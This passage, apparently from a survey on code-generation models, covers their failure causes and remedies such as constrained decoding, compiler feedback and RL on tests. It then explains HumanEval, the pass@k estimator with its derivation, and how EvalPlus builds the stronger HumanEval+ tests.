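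### Vague requests and forgotten requirements

A model has to fill in whatever the request leaves open, and it may choose something the user did not mean. Some prompts in *TREAT* (2025), an evaluation of code models, were accidentally ambiguous. The prompt template asked for "a {lang} script", so the Java version asked for "a Java script", and several models wrote JavaScript.

Code can fail to match a request even when the request is clear. In *SWE-INTERACT* (2026), agents worked on longer tasks in conversation with a simulated user, and GPT 5.5 labelled the causes of 287 failed runs. About 14% of the labels were for misreadings and bad assumptions, and about a third were for forgotten requirements, which the user had stated earlier and the agent never built. Another 12% were for requirements that the simulated user had never mentioned, which the agent could have met only by luck. A clearer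 request would help with the misreadings and the unmentioned requirements, but not with the forgotten ones. Benchmark tasks can also be vague, and then a reasonable program may fail the tests.

### Output that stops too early

Every model has a limit on the number of tokens it can return. If the output reaches that limit in the middle of a function, the parser usually rejects it, even when every token so far was right. Models that write out their reasoning first can reach the limit before they begin the program.

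*Enhancing SLMs for Sustainable Code Optimization in Radio-Astronomy* (2026) attributes 20% of the errors made by Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, and 23% of those made by the larger Qwen3-Coder-Next to endless reasoning loops. Raising the token limit would let a model finish an answer that was merely long, but a model stuck in a loop would use up the extra tokens too.

### Rewarding an answer over an admission

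A benchmark that counts passing programs gives zero to both a wrong program and "I don't know". A guess sometimes passes, so guessing never scores worse than abstaining. Training that uses the same scoring rewards the model for always producing a program. The earlier stage of training on example answers does not correct this either because, as Gao and colleagues point out, it contains no explicit signal about which tokens the model must not generate.

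The evidence for this cause is indirect. Dasu and colleagues found that the models they tested often wrote code for impossible requests. Training that favoured answering could explain this, but so could a failure to detect that the requests were impossible.

Models seem to have trouble noticing their own mistakes. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, tested ten recent models as coding agents on real Python projects, using tests the agents could not see. They also asked the models to review finished code, half of it correct. The verdicts were right 53% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The Claude models, among others, accepted most of the wrong code, while the GPT models rejected about half of the correct code. Rewarding honesty would help only when a model has some idea that it is wrong.

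### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding directly tests the idea that models break rules because nothing checks them during generation. It adds a checker to the generation loop and leaves the model itself unchanged:

1. The software draws the next token from the model's probabilities, as usual.
2. The checker works out whether the program so far, with this token added, could still be completed as a valid program.
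3. If it could, the software keeps the token. If it could not, the software sets the token's probability to zero and draws another.
4. The output may end only when the program is complete and valid.

An ordinary compiler cannot serve as the checker, because it would reject nearly every half-written program. The checker may enforce only the grammar of the language, or its types as well. In an example from Mündler and colleagues, CodeLlama 34B was writing a TypeScript function to test whether a piece of text is a whole number. It had stored a number in the variable `num` and had just written `parseInt(num`. In TypeScript, `parseInt` accepts only text. The two checkers treat possible continuations differently:

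| Continuation | Grammar only | Grammar and types |
|---|---|---|
| `;` | rejects | rejects |
| `, 10)` | accepts | rejects |
| `.toString()` | accepts | accepts |

Without a type checker, CodeLlama generated `, 10)`, and the program did not compile. The type checker tracks what each variable holds, then searches for operations that would turn a number into text, such as `.toString()`. With `, 10)` blocked, CodeLlama generated `.toString()` and finished the program correctly.

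Mündler and colleagues ran six open models on TypeScript versions of HumanEval and MBPP, another collection of short programming tasks. When the models wrote programs from a description, ruling out every syntax error would have removed 9% of the compile errors on HumanEval and 5% on MBPP. Enforcing the type rules as well removed 75% and 56%, respectively. This is good evidence for the first cause, because the same models, without retraining, made far fewer compile errors when a checker tested each token.

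Correctness improved much less. The share of programs that passed the tests rose by 3.5% in relative terms. For Qwen2.5 32B on HumanEval, it went from 79.6% to 81.8%. Most failures on these tasks were programs that compiled but gave wrong answers, and a type checker cannot check whether a program does what the user wanted. The programs that compiled only with the constraint were often correct, at least with stronger models. Of the 21 such programs by Qwen2.5 32B, 15 also passed the tests.

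Some compile errors remained under constrained decoding because the output never reached a valid end. In one case, the checker stopped CodeLlama from calling `.sort` on a number, which has no such method. The model wrote `.toString` instead and then kept adding calls until it reached the generation limit, without finishing the expression.

The method also has practical drawbacks. Generation took 39% longer on HumanEval and 52% longer on MBPP. Someone has to rebuild the type rules of each language in a form that can handle unfinished programs, and the software needs the model's token probabilities, which companies with closed models generally do not provide.

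### Feedback from compilers and tests

A simpler method is to let the model finish, compile and run the program, and send any error message back with a request to try again. This works with closed models and needs no special checker. In PROBE, two rounds of feedback raised the share of passed tests by an average of five percentage points across all five languages, with Rust gaining the most. Compile errors fell by four points, while runtime errors and wrong answers hardly changed.

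*Unreliable in Practice?* follows the individual errors after feedback:

| Original compile error | Still there | Gone, but tests fail | All tests pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing import | 20% | 68% | 12% |
| Undeclared variable | 24% | 71% | 5% |
| Incompatible types | 34% | 59% | 8% |

In most cases, the compile error had been hiding another fault. By contrast, most of the Qwen2.5 32B programs that type checking rescued turned out to be correct. The results probably differ because HumanEval problems are short, whereas these were contest problems and most of the models were weak. Runtime errors were harder to repair. About two-thirds of the programs with these errors still crashed or no longer compiled after feedback, and fewer than one in ten passed. The error message for a missing import identifies the line to add, but the message for a list index out of range doesn't show where the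 calculation went wrong.

Waiting until the program is finished to check it also means that everything after an early mistake may depend on that mistake. *Generative Compilation* (Mündler-Sasahara, Venev and colleagues, 2026) uses the ordinary Rust compiler on unfinished code. The software closes open brackets, fills the gaps with placeholders that fit any type, and compiles the result. If the compiler finds an error that no continuation could repair, the model receives the error message and starts again from there. Unlike constrained decoding, this gives the model the reason for the failure and lets it change earlier lines.

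One study tested seven models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT 5.3 Codex, on translating C libraries into Rust and on writing small Rust tools that had to use a recently changed library function. The second task tests the effect of outdated knowledge. For most combinations of model and task, early compiler feedback led to fewer compile errors and more correct programs than feedback at the end. The compiler checks code against the current version of the function, so its message can supply information that the training data lacked.

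An agent's own tests catch crashes but rarely misunderstandings, because an agent that has misread or forgotten a requirement writes tests with the same gap. The agents that Cuadron and Gupta studied ran tests before 97% of their submissions. Of the submissions that followed a successful run of those tests, 8.3% failed the hidden tests, compared with 8.6% of all submissions.

Even a very crude outside check does better. When Cuadron and Gupta told two of the models only that verification had failed, the models repaired 30% of their undetected mistakes in one round and 54% to 59% over eight. Telling the models once which tests had failed worked about as well as three rounds without that detail.

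### Access to documentation and package registries

If a model fails because it does not know a function, giving it the documentation should help. Gao and colleagues describe retrieval as a common remedy for hallucination. Software searches documentation or existing code and adds the relevant parts to the prompt. Retrieval suits private and recently changed libraries especially well, because general training would not cover them. A registry lookup, by contrast, can only confirm that a package exists, as the `pywfm` example showed.

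The Rust tasks with changed functions come closest to testing this remedy, with compiler messages in place of documentation. They support the idea that some failures come from missing facts and disappear once the model has them. They are weaker evidence for retrieval itself, which has to find the right page before the model makes the mistake. Neither documentation nor a registry lookup would catch a loop that stops one step early or a forgotten requirement.

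### Training on test results

Constrained decoding and feedback do not change the model. Developers can also use reinforcement learning, running the model's programs during training and rewarding it when they pass tests. Unlike training on text, this provides a signal that depends on what the code does.

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) compares a model before and after reinforcement learning on agentic coding tasks. Of 83 failed runs by the original model, 59% had passed at least 80% of the tests for the requested feature. Typically, the model had built most of the feature but left out one or two requirements. One task's many requirements included a component with methods to read and reset its statistics. The original model missed this requirement and failed 16 of 137 tests, while the trained model met it. The paper attributes the change to the reward, because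 every requirement has its own tests and the model loses part of its score if it omits one.

This account is based on a close reading of selected pairs of runs, so it shows what can change but not how often. The same reasoning suggests that training does not encourage a model to meet requirements that no test covers, because meeting them earns no reward. Admitting that a task is impossible also earns nothing unless someone has written a test for that.

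### What strong models still get wrong

Syntax and build errors have become rare in the strongest models, at least in popular languages. *RoadmapBench* (2026), where agents upgrade software from one version to the next, sorts failures by the stage where they occur. Build errors made up 15% of Claude Opus 4.6's failures and 4% of its successor Opus 4.7's. More than half of Opus 4.7's failures were faults in code that built successfully. In *ClassEval-Pro* (2026), where models write whole Python classes, only 0.6% of 500 failures were syntax errors, even though that category included undefined names. Faulty logic accounted for 56% of the failures, and broken links to other methods, fields or libraries for 38%.

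Smaller models still often make basic errors. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of server software, counted 76 failures from missing file paths for Qwen3-8B and 19 for GPT-5. Faulty logic caused more of GPT-5's failures (30), but missing files and packages were a significant source of failure for every model examined.

The most recent breakdown comes from Cuadron and Gupta, who tested ten agents, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The agents handled 20 requests in a row on the same project and failed 4,787 of about 55,500. A judge model grouped syntax errors with wrong files, knowledge gaps and unverified assumptions, which together made up 4.4% of failures. The agents could run their code before submitting it, which must partly explain the low figure. The largest group attributed to the agents, at 28%, was changes that broke something that had worked before. In nearly nine out of ten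 cases where existing tests broke, the agent had damaged a feature it had added in an earlier request. Omitted requirements made up 14% and wrong logic 11%.

These shares are rough. The first judge attributed a third of the failures to the benchmark. After a second judge reran the doubtful cases, the share attributed to unverified assumptions alone rose to 19%. In an earlier comparison, two judge models assigned the same label only 55% of the time. Broken features remained the largest group under both sets of labels.

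All of that code was in Python. Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues chose their two Rust tasks because compile errors are still frequent there, and they used those tasks to test models as strong as Claude Opus 4.8.

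## Functional correctness: HumanEval and the pass@k score

Most of the failure rates above come from running programs against tests. Until about 2021, researchers more often scored generated code by how closely its text matched a reference solution. Tests have since become the standard method, and researchers usually report the results as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes every test.

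### Why similar text can behave differently

The best-known text score is BLEU, which came from machine translation. It measures how many of a candidate's words, and runs of two, three and four words, also occur in the reference. For code, the "words" are names, brackets, operators and so on. *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) gives the formula, which for runs of up to four words is:

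```text
BLEU = BP × exp(w1·log p1 + w2·log p2 + w3·log p3 + w4·log p4)
```

Here p1 is the share of single words that match, p2 is the share of word pairs that match, and so on. Each weight w is normally a quarter. A run of words counts as a match at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. BP, the brevity penalty, lowers the score of candidates shorter than the reference and is otherwise 1.

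The reference solution for the `second_largest` task was `return sorted(set(numbers))[-2]`. Here are two other possible answers:

```python
return max(n for n in numbers if n != max(numbers))  # right
return sorted(set(numbers))[-1]                      # wrong
```

The first line finds the largest number that is not the maximum, which is what the task asks for. The second differs from the reference by one character and returns the maximum itself. BLEU ranks them the wrong way round:

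| Matches with the reference | Right program | Wrong program |
|---|---|---|
| Single words | 6 of 16 | 11 of 12 |
| Pairs | 3 of 15 | 9 of 11 |
| Runs of three | 2 of 14 | 8 of 10 |
| Runs of four | 1 of 13 | 7 of 9 |
| BLEU, out of 100 | 17 | 83 |

The same problem arises within a single expression. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) point out that `if (b)` and `if (b == true)` do the same thing when `b` is a Boolean. *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation* (2024) gives the opposite case, two Python snippets that differ only by a colon. Their text similarity is very high, but one may not parse.

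Exact matching would be worse, because it would reject every correct program that differs from the reference. *CodeBLEU* (Ren, Guo and colleagues, 2020) combines BLEU with comparisons of the programs' grammatical structure and of how values pass between variables. It agreed better with programmers' ratings than BLEU or exact matching did.

CodeBLEU works better for comparing models than for judging single programs. In *On the Impacts of Contexts on Repository-Level Code Generation*, CodeBLEU correlated with pass@1 at 0.92, but the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped considerably. Chen and colleagues found a similar overlap between the BLEU scores of Codex's correct and incorrect answers.

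*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev and Sokolov, 2022) compared six text scores with developers' grades of generated code. For one-line Python answers, no score reliably identified the better of two models when their scores differed by less than five points. In one task, which was to join the strings `'a'`, `'b'` and `'c'`, the answer `set(['a','b','b'])` scored 48 out of 100 on BLEU, although it joins nothing and has `'b'` in place of `'c'`.

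Evtikhiev and Sokolov still see a use for text scores. Tests take a lot of work to write for each new language and kind of task, and weak models may pass too few to be compared. A failed program can also be close to a correct one. In their example, the task is to remove the `None` values from a dictionary, and one failed answer uses the right general method but has an extra bracket. A developer would prefer that to an answer that only lists the dictionary's values. *CodeForge-MA* (2026) uses CodeBLEU to track training progress while pass rates are still hard to interpret, but never to choose between models.

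### What HumanEval contains

Chen and colleagues published HumanEval together with Codex. They wrote the problems by hand because Codex was trained on Python files from 54 million public GitHub repositories, which included solutions to many programming exercises. For example, more than ten public repositories contained solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces.

Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for OpenAI HumanEval* lists five parts for each of the 164 problems: an identifier, a prompt, a reference solution, the tests and the name of the function to test. The model receives only the prompt.

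EvalScope's *HumanEval*, part of the evaluation toolkit's documentation, reproduces the benchmark's first problem. The prompt contains an import line, the signature of a function named `has_close_elements`, and a docstring with two examples. The function takes a list of numbers and a threshold, and must report whether any two numbers are closer together than the threshold. Two of the tests use the list `[1.0, 2.0, 3.9, 4.0, 5.0, 2.2]`. The correct output is `True` for a threshold of 0.3 and `False` for 0.05, because the closest two numbers are 0.1 apart.

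To mark an answer, the software joins the prompt, the model's code and the tests into one program, and adds a line that starts the tests. With the miniature example from the dataset card, the result looks like this:

```python
def return1():
    return 1

def check(candidate):
    assert candidate() == 1

check(return1)
```

An `assert` statement raises an error if the comparison after it is false. The answer passes if the program finishes within the time limit without raising an error. Hugging Face distributes an adapted version of OpenAI's execution code that fails an answer for any error and discards whatever the program prints. A missing colon, an undefined name and a wrong return value therefore have the same effect on the score. OpenAI's *human-eval*, the original marking software, labels each answer only as passed, timed out or failed.

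Generated code can do damage, such as by deleting files, so Chen and colleagues ran it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that restricts access to the host computer and the network. OpenAI released the scoring software with the line that executes programs disabled, so that users would read a warning before enabling it.

The first results, from 2021, are now only of historical interest. They give the percentage of problems solved when the model had one, 10 or 100 attempts:

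| Model | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 6.4 | 11.3 | 21.4 |
| GPT-J 6B | 11.6 | 15.7 | 27.7 |
| Codex 300M | 13.2 | 20.4 | 36.3 |
| Codex 12B | 28.8 | 46.8 | 72.3 |

A general GPT model of the same size as the largest Codex solved none of the problems with one attempt, so Codex's results came from its extra training on code. Codex-S, which was also trained on correct standalone functions, the kind of program HumanEval tests, solved 37.7% with one attempt.

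Codex did much worse on requests with several steps. Chen and colleagues built artificial tasks by chaining simple operations on text, such as converting it to lower case and then removing every third character. A programmer who can chain two such operations can usually chain five, but Codex's pass rate fell by a factor of roughly two to three with each added operation.

### Deriving pass@k

The idea of allowing several attempts is older than HumanEval. Kulal and colleagues translated step-by-step descriptions into C++ and reported the share of problems solved within B attempts. Their system solved about 25% with its first translation and 44.7% within 100 attempts.

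Chen and colleagues estimate pass@k by generating more than k programs for each problem and calculating how often a random group of k would include at least one that passes. Generating only k programs and recording whether any of them passes is also right on average, but it is noisier because each problem contributes either 0 or 1.

Suppose that each program for a given problem passes with probability p, independently of the others. All k programs fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the true value of pass@k for this problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Nobody knows p, however. The researchers know only how many of the generated programs passed. Their estimate is:

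```text
pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
```

- n is the number of programs generated for the problem. Chen and colleagues used 200.
- c is the number of those programs that passed all the tests.
- k is the number of attempts allowed, which cannot be larger than n.
- C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, ignoring their order.

C(n, k) is the number of groups of k programs, and C(n−c, k) is the number of those groups in which every program failed. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of groups without a success. If fewer than k programs failed, every group contains a success and the estimate is 1. The benchmark score is the average of these estimates over all problems.

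For example, suppose 3 of 10 programs pass and k is 2. Of the C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs, C(7, 2) = 21 contain only failures, so the pass@2 estimate is 1 − 21/45, or about 0.533.

The naive formula replaces p with the observed pass rate, c/n, which gives 1 − 0.7², or 0.51. The two calculations differ in the second draw. After one failed program is drawn, 6 of the remaining 9 are failures, so the chance of drawing two failures is 7/10 × 6/9. The naive formula uses 7/10 × 7/10, as if the first program were returned to the pool. It therefore includes cases where the same failed program is drawn twice, even though that gives only one chance of success.

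If p were known to be exactly 0.3, the answer would be 0.51. The problem is that 3 out of 10 is only an estimate of p, and the resulting errors do not cancel out. A smaller case makes this visible. Let p be 0.5, and let a researcher generate two programs to estimate pass@2, whose true value is 0.75:

| Programs that pass | Probability | Naive formula | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
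| 1 | 1/2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | | 0.625 | 0.75 |

Either formula can give a wrong estimate in any single case. The naive formula is biased because its estimates average too low over many repetitions, while the other formula's estimates average to the true value.

This holds for every n and k, because any k of n independent programs are themselves k independent programs. They all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and averaging over all the possible groups does not change that. Chen and colleagues also prove it with algebra, using the fact that c follows a binomial distribution. In the sums below, i runs over the possible values of c that leave at least k failures:

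```text
average of C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)
  = Σ C(n−i, k) / C(n, k) · C(n, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
  = Σ C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−i)
  = (1−p)^k · Σ C(n−k, i) · p^i · (1−p)^(n−k−i)
  = (1−p)^k
```

The last sum disappears because it adds up all the probabilities of a binomial distribution with n − k trials, which total 1.

The bias can distort comparisons between results. The naive estimate rises towards the true value as n grows, so a team could report a better score by generating more programs from the same model. Chen and colleagues found that the gap had not fully closed even when n was more than five times k. At k = 1, both formulas give c/n.

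The binomial coefficients can be very large. C(200, 100), for example, has 59 digits. The published code avoids computing them by multiplying the factors 1 − k/i for every i from n − c + 1 to n. In the example with 10 programs, the product is 0.75 × 0.778 × 0.8 = 0.467, and subtracting it from 1 gives 0.533, as before.

The formula is valid only if the attempts are independent. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticises evaluations that take n to be the number of tests run on one program. This calculation does not estimate pass@k, because all the tests check a single attempt at the problem.

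Some random error remains even with the right formula. For MBPP, which has 974 problems, *Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) calculates worst-case margins of 1.4 and 2.0 percentage points under two settings. With the same numbers of samples, the margins for HumanEval would be about 2.4 times as wide, because it has only 164 problems. A one-point lead on HumanEval may therefore be due to chance.

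### Temperature and the number of attempts

To apply a temperature T, the software raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 80% and another 20%. A temperature of 0.5 changes these to 94% and 6%, and a temperature of 2 changes them to 67% and 33%. With greedy decoding, 100 attempts would in principle produce the same program 100 times, so pass@100 would equal pass@1.

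For a 679-million-parameter Codex model, Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. A higher temperature makes a typical attempt worse but the set of attempts more varied, which helps pass@100 because only one attempt needs to succeed.

Two pass@1 scores may also come from different decoding methods. Liu and colleagues measured WizardCoder-CodeLlama at 73.2% on HumanEval with greedy decoding, but at 61.6% with random sampling, even at the best of four temperatures. ChatGPT also scored 73.2% with greedy decoding but 69.4% with sampling, so the two models tie under greedy decoding and differ by about eight points under sampling.

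Two models can rank differently at pass@1 and pass@100. In the same study, CodeLlama 34B scored 52.0% at pass@1 with sampling, far below ChatGPT's 69.4%. At pass@100 it scored 95.0%, slightly above ChatGPT's 94.0%.

Codex's success rates on the three example problems mentioned earlier explain how this can happen:

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | over 99% | over 99% |
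| 0.17 | 17% | 84% | over 99% |
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 5% | 39% |

In pass@100, which allows 100 attempts per problem, a problem that the model solves about one time in six counts almost as much as one it nearly always solves. pass@100 is therefore closer to a measure of how many problems the model can solve at all, while pass@1 measures how often its answer is right.

pass@10 cannot be worked out from an average pass@1 either. A score of 30% could mean that a model always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the rest, in which case pass@10 is also 30%. It could equally mean that the model solves every problem 30% of the time, and then pass@10 is 97%.

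### Who picks the right program

Someone who asks for a function usually wants one answer, so pass@1 is the relevant score. A high pass@100 is useful to that person only if there is a way to identify a correct program among the 100. The benchmark does this with the hidden tests that decide the score, but those tests don't exist in ordinary use.

Chen and colleagues tried choosing one program from many attempts without running tests. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex-S produced at least one passing program for 77.5% of the problems. Choosing the program with the highest average token log-probability solved 44.5%, compared with 37.7% for a single attempt, which was only a small part of the possible gain.

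Checking attempts against a few known examples helps much more. The APPS problems come with three example inputs and outputs, which a user could also see. On the introductory problems, Codex solved 4.1% with one attempt and 25.0% when at least one of 1,000 attempts had to be correct. Choosing one program from the attempts that passed all three examples solved 22.8%.

If no examples exist, a model can write the tests. *CodeT* (2022) used tests written by a Codex model to choose among that model's programs, and raised the model's HumanEval pass@1 by 18.8 percentage points to 65.8%. Model-written tests helped less in *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), which compares methods of choosing among five programs on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems. They improved the result by 2.7 points over taking the first program, while public tests improved it by 8.1. In nearly two-thirds of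 cases, either there were no generated tests or every program failed them.

The model can also review its own programs. In *OpenCodeReasoning-II* (2025), self-review raised pass@1 by about six points, but the benefit levelled off as the number of programs grew, and pass@k stayed higher.

A majority vote does not reliably pick a correct program, because correct programs may be rare among the attempts. *FindStatBench* (2026), a benchmark of programs for combinatorics, reports that a Qwen3 model solved an average of 37.0% of tasks with one attempt and 46.9% when one correct program in five attempts was enough. Only 37.4% of the tasks had a correct program in at least three of the five attempts, so nearly all of the gain came from tasks the model solved only once or twice.

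pass@k with a large k is still useful in some settings. A company with a thorough test suite can generate many programs and keep one that passes. A researcher may want to know whether a model ever finds a solution, since training can make a rare success more frequent. If the program has to be right every time, however, a better measure is the probability that all k attempts succeed, sometimes written pass^k. A model with a 90% chance per attempt almost certainly succeeds at least once in ten, but succeeds ten times in a row only 35% of the time.

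### What a pass establishes

A program passes a HumanEval problem if it returns the expected output for every test input within the time limit. The problems have an average of 7.7 tests each, according to Chen and colleagues, so an incorrect program can still pass. Liu and colleagues note that for four problems, such as adding two numbers, the tests instead compare the program's output with the reference solution's on about 100 random inputs.

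Speed affects the result only through the time limit, which is four seconds by default in EvalScope. The correct `second_largest` program above recalculates the maximum for every number in the list. It would pass on short lists, but on a list of a million numbers it would need about a trillion steps. A time limit has more effect when the problems require efficient methods. On the APPS interview problems, Chen and colleagues found a passing program among 1,000 attempts for 3.7% of the problems, or 7.9% if they also accepted programs whose only fault was exceeding a three-second limit.

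The score doesn't measure security either. Suppose a task is to turn text such as `"42"` into a number. A program that used Python's `eval`, which executes text as code, would return 42 and pass, but anyone who controlled the input could run commands on the user's computer. Chen and colleagues warn that Codex can suggest insecure code.

The tests also don't check how the program is written. Misleading variable names, repeated lines and false comments make code harder to maintain, but they do not change the values it returns. Since HumanEval consists of short standalone functions, passing is weak evidence that a model can work within a large project, where other people have to read and change the code.

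## Test adequacy: how HumanEval+ finds wrong code that HumanEval accepts

HumanEval's problem 58 asks for the common elements of two lists in ascending order. ChatGPT's wrong answer, which passed every test, works like this shortened version of the code that Liu and colleagues show:

```python
def common(first, second):
    shared = sorted(set(first) & set(second))
    return list(set(shared))
```

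The `&` picks out the elements that both sets contain, and `sorted` puts them in order. The last line turns the sorted list into a set and back into a list, which can undo the sorting. One HumanEval test uses the lists `[4, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2, 4]`, and the program correctly returns `[2, 3, 4]`. But if both lists are `[6, 8, 1]`, it returns `[8, 1, 6]`.

The results differ because of how CPython, the standard version of Python, stores a set. A small set is a table of eight slots, numbered 0 to 7, and CPython chooses a slot for each element using a number called a hash, which it computes from the element. josh.r (2019) explained on Python's bug tracker that the hash of a small integer is nearly always the integer itself, and that the slot is the remainder after dividing the hash by 8. In Hettinger's *set object implementation*, CPython's source code for sets, the loop that lists a set's elements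 starts at slot 0 and works upwards.

| Slot | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set of 2, 3 and 4 | | | 2 | 3 | 4 | | | |
| Set of 1, 6 and 8 | 8 | 1 | | | | | 6 | |

The number 8 goes into slot 0, ahead of the 1. Whole numbers from 0 to 7 always come out in order, so someone who tested the program only with those would never see the fault. Longer lists can hide the fault too. When a set receives its fifth element, CPython moves the set to a table of 32 slots, where 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8 come out in order. The order can also change between versions of Python, so the same wrong program might pass on one computer and fail on another.

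HumanEval also tests the program on the lists `[5, 3, 2, 8]` and `[3, 2]`. If the second list had been `[8, 2]`, the program would have returned `[8, 2]` and failed. Test adequacy, which is how well a set of tests exposes wrong programs, therefore depends on the choice of inputs as well as their number.

### How EvalPlus generates tests

Liu and colleagues wrote EvalPlus, software that adds tests to an existing benchmark, and used it to turn HumanEval into HumanEval+, which has the same 164 problems. They first rewrote the reference solutions, because 18 of the originals were defective, and then generated test inputs in two stages.

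In the first stage, ChatGPT wrote about 30 seed inputs for each problem. The prompt contained the reference solution, a few of HumanEval's own test inputs and an instruction to write more in the same format. The instruction had three versions, asking for corner cases, difficult inputs or complex inputs. A language model is useful because some problems accept only inputs with a special structure, such as palindromes, and random changes would rarely produce valid inputs. But generating hundreds of inputs per problem this way would have been slow and expensive.

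The second stage, type-aware mutation, is ordinary software. It picks a random input from the pool, makes a small change that suits the type of data, and adds the result to the pool, where it can change again. The main rules are:

| Type of data | Possible changes |
|---|---|
| Number | add or subtract 1 |
| True or false | pick one at random |
| Text | remove, repeat or change a piece |
| List | remove or repeat an item, or insert or substitute a changed copy of one |
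| Dictionary | remove an entry, change its value, or add an entry with a changed key and value |

The software also reuses fragments from other inputs. It had up to an hour to produce about 1,000 further inputs per problem.

Two mutations are enough to expose the fault in ChatGPT's `common` function. Suppose that one of the seeds uses `[6, 7, 1]` for both lists:

| Step | First list | Second list | Correct result | ChatGPT's program |
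|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | `[6, 7, 1]` | `[6, 7, 1]` | `[1, 6, 7]` | `[1, 6, 7]` |
| Add 1 to the 7 in the first list | `[6, 8, 1]` | `[6, 7, 1]` | `[1, 6]` | `[1, 6]` |
| Add 1 to the 7 in the second list | `[6, 8, 1]` | `[6, 8, 1]` | `[1, 6, 8]` | `[8, 1, 6]` |

The first mutation exposes nothing, but the software keeps the result in the pool, and the next change starts from there.

Random changes can also produce inputs that the task rules out. The `second_largest` task promises at least two different values, but removing an item from `[4, 9]` leaves only one. The reference solution crashes on `[4]`, while another correct program might return nothing. Neither is wrong, because the task doesn't cover that case. Liu and colleagues therefore wrote input contracts for 83 of the 164 problems. A contract is a condition that every input has to meet, such as:

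```python
assert len(set(numbers)) >= 2
```

EvalPlus discards any input that breaks the contract. Without this check, correct programs could fail for handling a forbidden input differently from the reference solution.

EvalPlus marks an answer by running the reference solution and the model's program on the same input and comparing the results, a method called differential testing. Nobody has to work out the expected results by hand, so a problem can have hundreds of tests. The results must match exactly, except for a small tolerance on decimal numbers. A mistake in the reference solution would make correct programs fail.

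HumanEval+ also changes the time limit. HumanEval gave a program three seconds to finish all of a problem's tests, according to Liu and colleagues. HumanEval+ limits each test separately to four times the reference solution's running time or 200 milliseconds, whichever is longer.

HumanEval+ has an average of 764.1 tests per problem, about 80 times as many as HumanEval's 9.6. Without the four problems that use random comparisons, HumanEval's average is 7.3. Half of the problems in HumanEval+ have more than 980 tests, but at least one has only 12.

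### How many accepted programs were wrong

Liu and colleagues ran 26 models on both versions. The models are long out of date, but the comparison shows how many wrong programs the original tests had let through. These results are for one program per problem with greedy decoding:

| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval+ | Points lost | Accepted programs that HumanEval+ rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 12.2 | 20 of 145 (13.8%) |
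| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 9.8 | 16 of 120 (13.3%) |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama 34B | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 | 14 of 120 (11.7%) |
| Phind-CodeLlama 34B | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 | 7 of 117 (6.0%) |
| CodeLlama 34B | 51.8% | 42.7% | 9.1 | 15 of 85 (17.6%) |
| CodeGen 16B | 32.9% | 26.8% | 6.1 | 10 of 54 (18.5%) |
| InCoder 6.7B | 15.9% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 6 of 26 (23.1%) |

About one in seven of the GPT-4 programs that HumanEval accepted failed the stronger tests. The last column shows what the paper calls a "reduction", which is a relative figure, not a difference in percentage points. For GPT-4 and ChatGPT, the paper's text gives reductions of 13.1% and 12.6%, slightly lower than the values calculated from its table.

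The two measures can give opposite results. Of the models in the table, InCoder lost the fewest points, because it had few accepted programs to lose, but had the largest share of wrong programs among those accepted. The EvalPlus project page treats a small drop as a sign of rigorous code and a large one as a sign of fragile code. The share of accepted programs that are wrong is a better indicator of this than the points lost, though it is unreliable for very weak models. StableLM, for example, lost nothing but had solved only four problems.

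The stronger tests also changed the ranking. On HumanEval, ChatGPT and WizardCoder-CodeLlama tied for second place behind GPT-4, three problems ahead of Phind-CodeLlama. On HumanEval+, Phind-CodeLlama came second, followed by WizardCoder-CodeLlama and ChatGPT. Liu and colleagues present this as evidence that weak tests can lead to wrong rankings. However, the margins are small. On HumanEval+, ChatGPT solved two fewer problems than WizardCoder-CodeLlama and six fewer than Phind-CodeLlama.

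Both changes in rank depended on greedy decoding. With random sampling, Phind-CodeLlama was already ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval, by 71.6% to 69.4%, and WizardCoder-CodeLlama stayed behind ChatGPT on HumanEval+, by 54.5% to 62.5%. The random-sampling comparison probably favors the open models, because each one's reported score is its best from four temperatures, while ChatGPT was sampled at only one.

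Strong models' scores fell less when they had 100 attempts at each problem. ChatGPT's pass@100 fell only from 94.0% to 91.1%, because at least one of its attempts was usually correct. CodeLlama 34B had been one point ahead of ChatGPT on this measure but fell to 89.4%.

Averaged over the models, the pass rate fell on 156 of the 164 problems, including easy ones. Among the faults, Liu and colleagues mention mishandled conditions in a date checker, the lost order in problem 58 and slow programs for Fibonacci-like sequences, which recalculate values instead of storing them. Some of these slow programs would eventually have returned the right number, so the last column of the table includes programs that were too slow as well as programs that gave wrong results.

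### Reducing 764 tests to 16

Hundreds of tests per program take a long time to run, especially when researchers generate 200 programs for each problem. Liu and colleagues therefore also made HumanEval+ Mini, which has an average of 16.1 tests per problem. They looked for a small group of tests that would still meet three requirements:

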